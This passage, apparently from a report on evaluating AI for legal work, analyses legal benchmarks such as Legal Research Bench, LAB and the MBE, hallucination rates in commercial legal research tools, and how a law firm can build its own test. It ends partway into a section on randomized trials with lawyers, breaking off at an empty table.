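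ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Gemini's ranks differ by ten places, which adds 100 to the sum of d². Gemma's differ by six, which adds 36, and the other ten models together add 70, for a total of 206. The correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 206) ÷ (12 × 143), or about 0.28.

That correlation is weak and very uncertain. Even if the twelve models were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.73. But two are Qwen models, four are models that Thomson Reuters made from them, and three are Claude models. Removing Gemini alone raises the correlation to 0.62.

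The same calculation was applied to the other tests, including two that are closer to exams. One is LEXam with four answer options, and the other is LegalBench, a collection of 162 short legal tasks such as deciding what a clause means.

| Test | Rank correlation with the MBE |
|---|---|
| ContractScrub | 0.93 |
| LEXam (English questions) | 0.86 |
| LegalBench | 0.69 |
| PRBench Hard | 0.64 |
| Query Sufficiency | 0.32 |
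| LAB | 0.28 |

The models ranked in almost the same order on the MBE as on ContractScrub, although finding drafting errors is very different from choosing between four answers. This is evidence in favor of the exam. Model size may explain part of the match, as Kearns's work suggests, and a high correlation is little indication of how good the models are. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models on ContractScrub, still missed on average about a third of the errors the lawyers had marked.

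MBE scores poorly predicted results on the two tests that depend most on skills an exam leaves out: noticing that a fact is missing and working through many documents. GPT-5.4 came third on the MBE but second to last on Query Sufficiency. Twelve models are too few to distinguish neighboring values in the table, so only the gap between the top and bottom values deserves much weight.

Three of the models allow a better comparison, because they are successive versions of one model. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5 397B, trained it to follow different values (Snowdon 1.0-Large), and then trained it further for professional work (Thomson 1.0-Large). Its MBE score rose at each stage, from 86.8% to 88.0% to 90.8%. Its LAB score fell from 70.6% to 56.3% and then jumped to 85.7%. A developer who checked only the MBE would have seen steady progress and missed a serious loss in the middle. (The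 two small Thomson Reuters models had no such drop.)

Thomson Reuters had an interest in these results because it made four of the models and two of the tests, ContractScrub and Query Sufficiency. Chen and colleagues ran every model through the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. But for a chart that averages LAB with another benchmark, they took the rival models' results from public leaderboards, so the LAB results may not be fully comparable.

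### Legal Research Bench

The evaluation company Vals AI built a test of legal research, one of the most common jobs in a law office. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 413 questions about US law, which require research to answer. Fifteen practicing attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. They invented fact patterns so that a model couldn't just recall an answer, and gave a date for the answer where the law might change.

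One of the published questions concerns a Virginia trucking company that leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The trailers broke down, and the manufacturer went bankrupt and stopped honoring its warranty. The trucking company wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance company and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects, and the model has to find the law itself to answer.

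The models work as agents that can search the web and a database of court opinions, read what they find, and spend up to three hours on a question. The attorneys wrote an average of 9.4 criteria per question, each of which they considered necessary for a correct answer. Each criterion is worth one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and all the web addresses it cites are valid. The all-pass rate is the share of questions for which a model's answer passes.

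| Model | All-pass rate | Share of points earned | Authorities cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 10.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 80.1% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.8% | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 4.4 |

These are seven of the thirteen models. The best of them earned most of the points but gave a complete answer less than half the time. Without search tools, it gave one 8.7% of the time. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned slightly more of the points than MiniMax-M3 but gave fewer complete answers.

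Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked tenth of the thirteen models, so its poor result on LAB was probably not specific to that benchmark. It made the fewest tool calls and cited less than half as many authorities as Claude Opus 4.8. But more searching alone does not ensure a good result. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls a question, four times as many as Opus, and passed only 15.5%.

Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one three-point criterion, and these made up about 41% of the failures. Another 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed because of a bad citation. The all-pass rate ranged from 44.2% on health law to 14.9% on family law. It was 20.4% on questions where authorities conflicted or several bodies of law applied, compared with 29.9% on other questions. The MBE avoids unsettled law, so it can't detect this weakness.

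GPT-5.4 graded all the answers, so the results depend on how well it grades. To check this, three attorneys and the model each marked 341 criteria across 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the model does at least as well as the human baseline, but they are comparing its agreement with a majority to agreement between individual attorneys. The 83.4% figure implies that all three attorneys agreed on about 75% of the criteria and split two to one on the rest, so the average attorney agreed with the majority on about 92%. That last figure is somewhat inflated, because each attorney's own vote helps to form the majority. The automated grader is probably about as reliable as one attorney, or slightly less so, and the check covered only 15 questions.

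Newer models do better. Gemini 4 Carbon led the public leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), in the results of November 5, 2026. Its all-pass rate was 55.77%, or 116 of the 208 questions that Vals AI keeps secret for testing. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second with 115 questions (55.29%). Muse Spark cost $0.59 and took about five minutes per question, while Fable 5.1 cost $23.06 and took almost an hour. The comparison with the earlier 42.9% is rough because that figure covers all 413 questions, but a rise of 13 points is too large to be only luck. Even so, the leading model's answers were incomplete or badly sourced on 92 of the 208 questions.

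### Finishing a whole matter

LAB tasks each have more requirements than those in Legal Research Bench, and models rarely meet all of them. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran several models on all 1,251 LAB tasks, which have a median of seven source documents and 57 criteria. They tested each model in a general-purpose agent harness and then, unchanged, with their own system, Parthenon, which adds written procedures, legal reference data, and automatic checks of dates, numbers and citations.

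| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully passed | Criteria met with Parthenon | Tasks fully passed with Parthenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.2% | 1.12% | 82.0% | 3.36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.6% | 1.12% | 77.8% | 3.04% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 3.76% | 89.9% | 10.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 11.83% | 90.2% | 11.99% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Parthenon met about 90% of the criteria but completed only 12% of the tasks. Without Parthenon, it met 7.4 percentage points fewer of the criteria but completed almost as many tasks, 148 instead of 150. Nearly all of the improvement was on tasks where the model still missed at least one other criterion.

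The gains with Parthenon may not carry over fully to new legal matters. Its library contains 1,251 procedures, as many as there are tasks in the benchmark, and Geng and Liu designed the system to revise its procedures after graded failures. They removed facts, names and answers from the feedback to guard against leaks, but procedures written with these tasks in mind may still fit the tasks unusually well.

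The results also show how much a LAB score depends on the harness. When Geng and Liu prompted GPT-5.4-mini directly, it met 56.5% of the criteria, compared with 82.0% in Parthenon. Haiku 4.5 met 71.6% in their tests without Parthenon, but Chen and colleagues reported 60.5%. A difference of that size could move a model several places in a ranking of twelve, which is another reason to treat the correlation of 0.28 with caution.

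At first sight, a model that meets 90% of criteria ought to complete even fewer tasks than 12%. If every task had 57 criteria, and the model met each one with a probability of 0.9 regardless of the others, the chance of meeting them all would be

0.9⁵⁷ ≈ 0.0025

That is a quarter of one percent, or about three of the 1,251 tasks. Sonnet completed 150.

The calculation is wrong because failures cluster. Some tasks are much easier than others, and overlooking one document can cause a model to miss several criteria. Suppose a model meets 99% of the criteria on the easiest fifth of the tasks and 88% on the rest. Its average would be 90.2%, the same as Sonnet's. With 57 criteria per task, it would complete 56% (0.99⁵⁷) of the easy tasks and almost none of the others, or about 11% overall. Some tasks also have fewer than 57 criteria, which makes them easier to complete.

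This bunching is good news for a law firm because a model may be dependable on some kinds of matter even though its overall completion rate is low. The firm would have to test each kind separately to find out which. Average accuracy also has to be very high before whole tasks become reliable. If each task had 57 independent criteria, a model would have to meet 98.8% of them on average to complete half of its tasks.

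### Whether all-pass is too strict

Under all-pass grading, a memo that meets 56 of 57 criteria gets the same score as a blank page. That seems harsh if a lawyer is going to edit the memo anyway, because a supervising lawyer doesn't expect a perfect first draft and would rather start from a good one than from nothing. All-pass grading also ignores differences in importance, so a memo can fail for a missing heading just as it can for a missed deadline.

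The case for the strict rule is that an incomplete answer can still look plausible, as Drozdov and colleagues point out. In the software deal, a memo that discusses seven contracts correctly and overlooks the eighth reads just like a complete one. To find and fix the omission, the lawyer may have to read all eight contracts, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

How much a mistake matters in an edited draft therefore depends on how easily an editor would notice it. Geng and Liu sorted the failures by cause. With Parthenon, Sonnet failed 9.8% of the criteria, or five to six in a typical task. Among failures with a known cause, the largest group was missing facts and entities, at 2.5 percentage points, followed by wrong or missing numbers and dates, at 1.7. Formatting problems, which an editor can spot from the draft alone, accounted for 0.6. So most of the errors they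 could classify are ones a lawyer would have to check against the source documents.

All-pass grading also magnifies a grader's mistakes. In the check of Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected about 10% of the criteria the attorneys had accepted. If those mistakes were independent, a perfect answer with nine criteria would pass only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The real effect must be much smaller, because the model and the attorneys agreed on the overall verdict for 86.7% of the answers. But some of the published failures are probably correct answers that the grader misjudged. Drozdov and colleagues also didn't have other lawyers answer the questions under the same conditions, so nobody knows what all-pass rate a competent attorney would get.

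A compromise is to be strict only about the criteria that matter most. Vals AI does this in a benchmark for financial analysts, where an answer scores zero if it misses any "dealbreaker" criterion and otherwise earns partial credit on the remaining criteria. The three-point criteria in Legal Research Bench could serve the same purpose. Across the thirteen models, about 27% of answers met every criterion, but about 70% met every three-point criterion.

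The all-pass standard is about right for a level 4 claim, that a lawyer can rely on the model with limited checking, as long as every criterion describes something the client needs. It is too strict as the only measure for a level 3 claim, where a lawyer checks everything. For that claim, a buyer would learn more from the share of drafts without a serious error and the time a lawyer takes to find and fix the errors in the rest.

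### What lawyers prefer

Lists of criteria can miss qualities that experienced lawyers recognize but find hard to write down, such as good judgment about what to emphasize. An alternative is to show lawyers two pieces of work and ask which is better. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 was given different prompts to produce work at three levels of quality. Practicing attorneys then graded some of the work against criteria and compared other work in pairs.

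Direct comparisons matched the intended order of quality much better than the criteria did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 versus 0.150, and took less than half as much time. The gap was smaller for individual judgments. The better work won 66.9% of the time in direct comparisons and 54.2% under the criteria, where chance would give 50%. A single lawyer's preference is therefore fairly weak evidence of quality, but combining many preferences gives strong evidence.

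These results are a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on criteria alone, although the criteria in this experiment added and subtracted points for both style and substance, and not all of them were requirements for a correct answer. Preferences are also limited, because they show only which of two memos is better, and both may have missed the same contract.

The largest set of preferences comes from the Thomson report. Chen and colleagues had 35 attorney editors write questions like those they would ask in daily work and then compare two answers without knowing which system had produced them. They compared Thomson 1.0-Large with three OpenAI models and two Claude models. On the 2,009 legal questions, the attorneys preferred Thomson 1.0-Large in 54% to 64% of comparisons and the other model in 26% to 33%, depending on the model.

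The comparison was unfair as a test of the models because Thomson could search the company's legal databases, while its rivals had only the open web. When Chen and colleagues compared the full Thomson system with a version limited to news searches, attorneys preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the limited version on 24%. Much of Thomson's lead may therefore come from the sources it could search.

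The individual ratings are better evidence of what models can do for lawyers. Attorneys rated whether each answer was legally sound, giving 100 points for yes, 50 for somewhat and 0 for no. All six systems averaged about 85 to 92 for soundness. For usefulness, Thomson averaged 84 to 87 and its rivals 76 to 79. So even general-purpose models with web access gave answers that practicing lawyers mostly considered sound and useful, which supports a level 3 claim for questions of this kind.

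The results don't support much more than that. More than three-quarters of the legal tasks were research or general legal questions, and only 5% involved analyzing documents. An average of 88 for soundness could mean that 12% of answers were unsound, or that 24% were only somewhat sound. The ratings also depend on attorneys noticing what is wrong with an answer. For Legal Research Bench, attorneys worked out in advance what a correct answer must contain, and models that earned more than 80% of the points still failed most questions.

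### Building a test for one task

Public benchmarks can help a law firm decide which models to try, but the firm also needs to know how well a model does the firm's own work. Suppose a firm advises people who buy commercial buildings. Before each purchase, its lawyers read dozens of leases and report when each lease ends and whether the tenant can renew or transfer it. The firm wants to know if a model can prepare these reports.

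The firm should begin by defining the task narrowly. "Reviewing leases" is too vague to test, but "reporting six listed terms from a commercial lease and its amendments" is specific enough. The firm should also decide who will use the reports and how thoroughly that person will check them, since this determines how many mistakes it can accept. It could infer little about loan agreements from a good result on leases, just as a model's results on health law are a poor guide to its results on family law.

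Next, the test needs real examples. The safest method is to draw closed files at random, because lawyers asked for typical leases will tend to remember tidy ones or famous disasters. The sample should include bad scans, handwritten changes and files with a missing amendment. Some leases should omit one of the six terms, so that the correct report is that the term is missing. Others should include all six, to catch a model that reports terms as missing when they are present, a fault that Query Sufficiency can't detect.

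Lawyers should write the criteria before they see any of the model's work, or they may unconsciously adjust their standards to it. Chen and colleagues ask for criteria that a professional in the same field can apply correctly without experience in the particular niche. "Covers renewal adequately" is too vague to meet that standard, so a lawyer could instead write "States that the tenant must give notice by March 31, 2028 to renew." The firm should mark each criterion where a failure could harm a client. Writing the criteria is the expensive part of the work. At the four hours per question that Legal Research Bench required, 100 items would take 400 hours of attorneys' time, although a lease with six terms should need much less.

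The firm should then divide the leases into two groups. It can use one group to try prompts and settings as often as it likes, but it must keep the other for the final test. Otherwise the result will be too high, for the same reason that Bommarito and Katz's best score for GPT-3.5 was too high. The firm should also keep the test leases off the internet and away from anyone who might train a model on them. Vals AI, for example, has published only five of the 413 questions in Legal Research Bench.

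If another model grades the reports, lawyers have to check its grading. At least two lawyers should mark the same sample of reports independently and discuss their disagreements only afterward. Where they can't agree, a third lawyer decides, and the firm rewrites the criterion if it was unclear. The automated grader should then mark the same sample. The most important measure is how often it accepts a report with a serious error, which a good overall agreement rate can hide if serious errors are rare. GPT-4o gave inflated grades in Karp and colleagues' Polish experiment, which is a good reason not to skip this check. Lawyers can also compare some of the reports in pairs to catch faults that the criteria don't cover.

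The firm also sets the pass mark before seeing the results. One sensible choice is the error rate of its present method, which it can measure by having junior lawyers report on some of the same leases and grading their reports blind. Ruling out a high rate of serious errors takes a fairly large sample. If a model makes no serious errors on n leases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its serious error rate is about 3 ÷ n. A model that makes none on 40 leases could therefore still have a serious error rate of 7%. To be confident that the rate is below 2%, the firm would need about 150 leases without a serious error.

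Developers replace their models every few months, so the firm should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the search system changes. It should look at individual leases as well as the average, because an upgrade could improve the average while making the reports on one kind of lease worse. On Legal Research Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, but it also failed 39 that GPT-5.5 passed.

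Changing the test can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, another evaluation company, each run their own version of LAB, and Vals AI warns that its current results can't be compared with those from its earlier version or with Artificial Analysis's. A firm that adds leases or rewrites criteria should therefore run both the old and new models on the new test. If it no longer has access to the old model, it can at least regrade that model's saved reports under the new criteria.

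## Experiments with retrieval of legal sources

On the MBE, a model answers from memory, but a legal research tool can look up the law first. Some vendors have presented retrieval augmentation as a cure for hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes Casetext's claim that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" and LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." If retrieval worked that well, what a model remembers, and therefore its exam score, would matter much less.

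### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the florist's lawyer asks a research tool whether her client owes rent for the months after the tailor moved in. A typical system answers in five steps, each of which can fail in a different way. The real failures described below come from Magesh and colleagues' tests of three commercial tools in spring 2024.

The system first uses the question to search for documents. It may look for those that contain the same words, or convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for documents with similar embeddings. The case that settles the florist's dispute may discuss "assignees" and "privity of estate" without mentioning a shop, so the search can miss it. A searcher often has to identify the legal issue before she can find the law. One test question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over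 a fatal plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

Next, the system ranks the documents and keeps the closest matches, but these may still be the wrong law. A case from another state might be almost identical to the florist's, while courts in her own state follow a different rule. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court. When the researchers asked it for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther.

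The system then passes text from these documents to the model. Court opinions are long, so the model may receive only excerpts, and an excerpt can contain an old rule without the passage in which the court rejects it. That may be why Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching drivers' cars as still valid and cited the decision that had overruled it. The vendors don't reveal exactly which text the model receives, so Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model lacked the relevant passage or received it but didn't use it.

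The model can misinterpret even the right document when it writes its answer. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters tool, stated that a court had recognized players' rights to things they made in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. In another answer, the tool stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

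Finally, the system attaches citations, either while the model writes or afterward. The typical failure is citing a real case that doesn't support the statement. Lexis+ AI cited a Nevada trial court's decision for a rule about appeals that the decision doesn't contain. Westlaw's tool sometimes made a less obvious error, stating a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations in a second pass and left out any case that Westlaw's records marked as overruled. If so, the second pass left the bad rule in the answer but omitted the link that would have shown the lawyer that the case was overruled.

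### Bar questions as a search test

In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured how often search systems find the right law for a bar exam question. They collected 1,195 MBE questions from past exams and 1,815 practice questions from Barbri, a test-preparation company. For each question, the system had to search about 857,000 passages for one that explains the governing rule. A law student found the passages for the past exam questions by searching Westlaw. For the Barbri questions, the researchers used the explanations in the answer key.

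A standard keyword search put the right passage among its first ten results for only 5.0% of the bar questions. It did so for 40.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a general test that includes questions such as where the bowling hall of fame is. The page that answers that question probably contains the words "bowling" and "hall of fame." A bar question tells a story about particular people, while the rule that decides it is usually stated in abstract terms.

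Embedding models did somewhat better. The best of them has a published overall rate of 15.3%, but there must be an error somewhere, because it scored 3.3% on the past exam questions and 11.9% on the Barbri questions, and an overall rate can't be higher than both. Whichever figure is right, the model missed most of the passages.

Some systems improved much more when GPT-3.5 first identified the legal issue and wrote a likely rule, which the researchers added to the search. Keyword search rose to 11.3%, and the best system reached 17.6%. Paraphrasing the question didn't help. Recognizing which rule a set of facts calls for, which the MBE does test, is therefore useful in research even when the model can look up the law.

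These rates probably understate how often the systems found useful law. Many opinions restate the same rule, but only the passage the researchers had marked counted as correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore also checked whether the passages helped models answer the questions.

| Model | No passage | Retrieved passage | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 45.0% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.2% | not tested | 68.8% |
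| GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% |

The retrieved-passage figure for Llama 3 8B is its best result with any of the search methods. Having the right passage raised accuracy by 13 to 20 points, but the models still got 31% to 43% of the questions wrong. A statement of the law alone would probably help less, because Barbri's explanations often apply the rule to the facts of the question, which nearly gives away the answer. One of them sets out when the Constitution binds private schools and then explains why it doesn't bind the school in the question.

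Actual retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's score by half a point. The search system ranked the right passage first for only 2.8% of the questions. If the right passage adds 13 points and the wrong ones make no difference, the expected gain is 0.028 × 13, or about 0.4 points.

Retrieval helped far more in a second test, which had 6,853 yes-or-no questions about state housing law. GPT-4o-mini answered 48.2% correctly from memory, no better than chance. It answered 71.7% correctly with retrieved statutes and 78.0% when given the right ones. The search was easier because the system looked only at statutes from the state in question. The best search method found at least one relevant statute among its first ten results for 69% of the questions. Retrieval also had more to add, since the model is unlikely to have memorized every state's eviction rules.

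All of these models are now old, and today's best models answer more than 90% of MBE questions correctly without retrieval. But the difference between the two tests still matters for anyone choosing a research tool. The MBE covers general rules that leading models can mostly reproduce without looking them up, so retrieval can't improve their scores much. Clients' problems often depend on one state's current statutes. Retrieval can help a great deal with these problems, but a model's MBE score is weak evidence of how well it would use those statutes.

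### Questions about real cases

In early tests of what models remembered about actual court decisions, they did much worse than on exams. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew random cases from every level of the federal courts and asked four models about them without retrieval. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. GPT-4 did best but still hallucinated on 58% of the questions, while Llama 2 hallucinated on 88%.

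GPT-4 had answered about 76% of MBE questions correctly, so a model could know the general rules well and still be unreliable about the cases behind them. The 58% isn't an error rate for legal work, because many federal cases are obscure, the models did better on prominent ones, and a sensible lawyer would look up a case instead of asking a model to remember it.

The models also often answered as if a false assumption in the question were true. Their stated confidence poorly predicted whether their answers were right, so a lawyer couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

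### Commercial research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues then tested whether retrieval had solved the problem. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test to avoid the charge of picking questions that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

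The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no sources for its main points. Another person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

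| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but none came close to zero. Ask Practical Law AI tied for the lowest rate only because it didn't fully answer many of the questions. Almost half of the complete answers it gave were wrong or badly sourced.

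Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw had more opportunities to make a mistake. Assuming errors are equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 26% of its answers if they had been as long as Westlaw's (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant case, contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. These shares are rough, since Lexis+ AI hallucinated on only about 34 questions and Westlaw on about 67, and an answer could have several causes. But they suggest that Lexis+ AI would have gained most from better search and Westlaw from a better model. Westlaw's tool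 appeared to run on GPT-4, and newer models probably misread fewer cases.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson objected that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for researching statutes and cases, and that the right tool was AI-Assisted Research. The objection was fair, because Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's practical guides and articles. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had challenged an executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations to "nearly zero," although the executive was talking about AI-Assisted Research, which they hadn't tested.

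The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had repeatedly refused them access to AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the company gave them access after the first version of the study came out, and that they then added the tool to the study. It gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also twice as many hallucinated ones.

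Thomson Reuters then argued that the study's questions were unrepresentative. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the study included "question types we very rarely or never see." In the company's own tests on questions like those its customers ask, the tool was about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

Magesh and colleagues responded that they wanted to know whether retrieval had eliminated hallucination, as the marketing suggested, and chose hard questions because those most need research. They said they never meant to estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, where only the vendors know what customers ask.

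The two accuracy figures don't necessarily conflict, because the study's 42% excludes correct answers without sources and comes from harder questions. But unusual questions can't explain the whole gap, because the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which were among the most artificial in the set. Even if the company's 90% is right, one answer in ten is wrong, which is far from "nearly zero."

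In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis wrote that it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations, by which it meant that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues pointed out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard, even when the case was irrelevant. LexisNexis also wrote that a newer version had addressed many of the problems.

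Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, preferred the term "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean an outright fabrication. "Errors" would be clearer for lawyers, since most of those in the study's published examples involve real cases. The change of term wouldn't make them less serious. A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but she has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support a claim.

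Thomson Reuters also argued that customers could usually spot an inaccurate answer quickly by using the cited references and Westlaw's tools for checking whether a case is still good law. This is a reasonable defense of a level 3 claim, in which a lawyer checks everything, but it is weaker for answers in which the tool relied on an overruled case without citing it.

### Models with and without search tools in 2026

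Newer research agents are less likely to fail because of one bad search, since they can check whether the results address the right issue and search again if they don't. Drozdov and colleagues measured how much search tools help by giving thirteen models the questions in Legal Research Bench twice, once with web and case-law search and once without any tools. The table includes five of the models.

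| Model | All-pass rate without tools | All-pass rate with tools | Points earned without tools | Points earned with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.1% | 23.2% | 52.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Tools raised the all-pass rate by 22.5 percentage points on average, and the weakest model with tools beat the strongest model without them. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63% of the points, so it could produce much of the relevant law from memory, but rarely enough for a complete answer.

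The comparison somewhat overstates the value of search. Without tools, each model had to answer in a single step instead of working through the problem in stages. It also had to recall web addresses from memory, and one invalid address fails the whole answer. But broken addresses can't be the main explanation, because the share of points earned, which depends only on the criteria, also fell by 25.6 percentage points on average.

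Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest MBE score of the thirteen models that Chen and colleagues tested, but it ranked fourth without tools and tenth with them. The MBE is also taken without tools, so its score may be a better guide to what a model remembers than to how well it does research. One model's results can't establish this, but Gemini's poor result on Harvey's benchmark is consistent with it.

Good research and good citations don't always go together. Roughly one in seven answers that met every criterion still failed the source check. On the question about the leased trailers, Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every criterion, but cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but it missed one criterion. Grok 4.3 never searched the database of court opinions and earned 76% of the points.

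Models no longer seem especially weak at recognizing outdated law. They passed 28.7% of the questions that depended on whether a rule was still valid, about the same as their overall rate. They did worse when they had to reconcile several authorities, which a search engine can't do for them.

Developers can also train a model to make better use of the documents it receives. Chen and colleagues rewarded their Thomson models during training for using sources faithfully and citing them accurately. On a group of legal tests that combine document processing with retrieval, Thomson 1.0-Large scored 79.7%, the Qwen model it was built on scored 74.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. The rewards may have contributed to the improvement over Qwen, but the researchers changed much else in the model, and these tests don't measure citation accuracy separately.

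### Which errors remain

Retrieval is most useful for filling gaps in a model's memory, such as a recent decision, a local statute or the exact wording of a rule. A system that links every citation to a document in its own database is unlikely to cite an invented case. Lawyers should still be suspicious of citations without links, which LexisNexis itself told users to review for accuracy.

Software can catch some of the remaining errors by testing whether a link works, whether a case comes from the right state and whether a later court has overruled it. The last check can be difficult because a court may overrule a case on only one point. It also misses a newer case that repeats a rule from an overruled one. In one test by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated standard for abortion restrictions and supported it with a case that no court had overruled, but that described a Supreme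 Court decision the Court had since overturned.

It is harder to check automatically whether a source supports the statement that cites it. The source check in Legal Research Bench confirms that a web address leads to the authority named, but an answer can pass and still misdescribe the case. A second model could compare each statement with the cited passage and flag doubtful ones, but it might misread the passage too, so a lawyer should read the source for any point that matters to the client.

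Omitted authorities are the hardest errors to find because there is no citation to check. The lawyer has to run a separate search or know the field well enough to notice what is missing.

Retrieval also can't supply facts that nobody has collected, such as whether the florist signed a form taking on the lease.

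## Trials with lawyers and law students

A model assists lawyers only if their work turns out better, or takes less time, than it would have without the model. Testing the model alone can't show whether it does, because a lawyer may ignore a good suggestion, accept a bad one, or spend longer checking a draft than she would have spent writing it. A co-author of one recent trial argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that what matters is whether lawyers using AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't.

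Lawyers who choose to use AI are hard to compare with those who don't. They may be younger, better with software or busy with more routine matters, and any of these differences could explain why they finish sooner. Randomly assigning the tool makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average results estimates the tool's effect. Graders who don't know who used the tool can't favor either group. This kind of trial is the most direct test of a level 3 claim.

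### GPT-4 in 2023

In an early experiment with law school exams, Choi and Schwarcz (*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, 2023) found that GPT-4 significantly improved students' scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essay questions. The evidence is only suggestive because the groups with and without the model were imperfectly matched, but the result resembles the gap between GPT-4's own MBE and written scores.

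The first randomized trial with realistic legal work followed that summer. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four assignments to 59 students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota Law School. After about two hours of training videos, each participant used GPT-4 for two assignments and no AI for the other two. The researchers told participants to imagine a client who wanted to keep fees down, and to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervising attorney. They timed their own work. One researcher graded all the answers to each assignment without knowing who had used GPT-4.

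The third column of the table shows the change in grade divided by the standard deviation of the grades without GPT-4, calculated from the published figures.

| Assignment | Average grade (out of 4.0), without → with GPT-4 | Change in standard deviations | Minutes, without → with GPT-4 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
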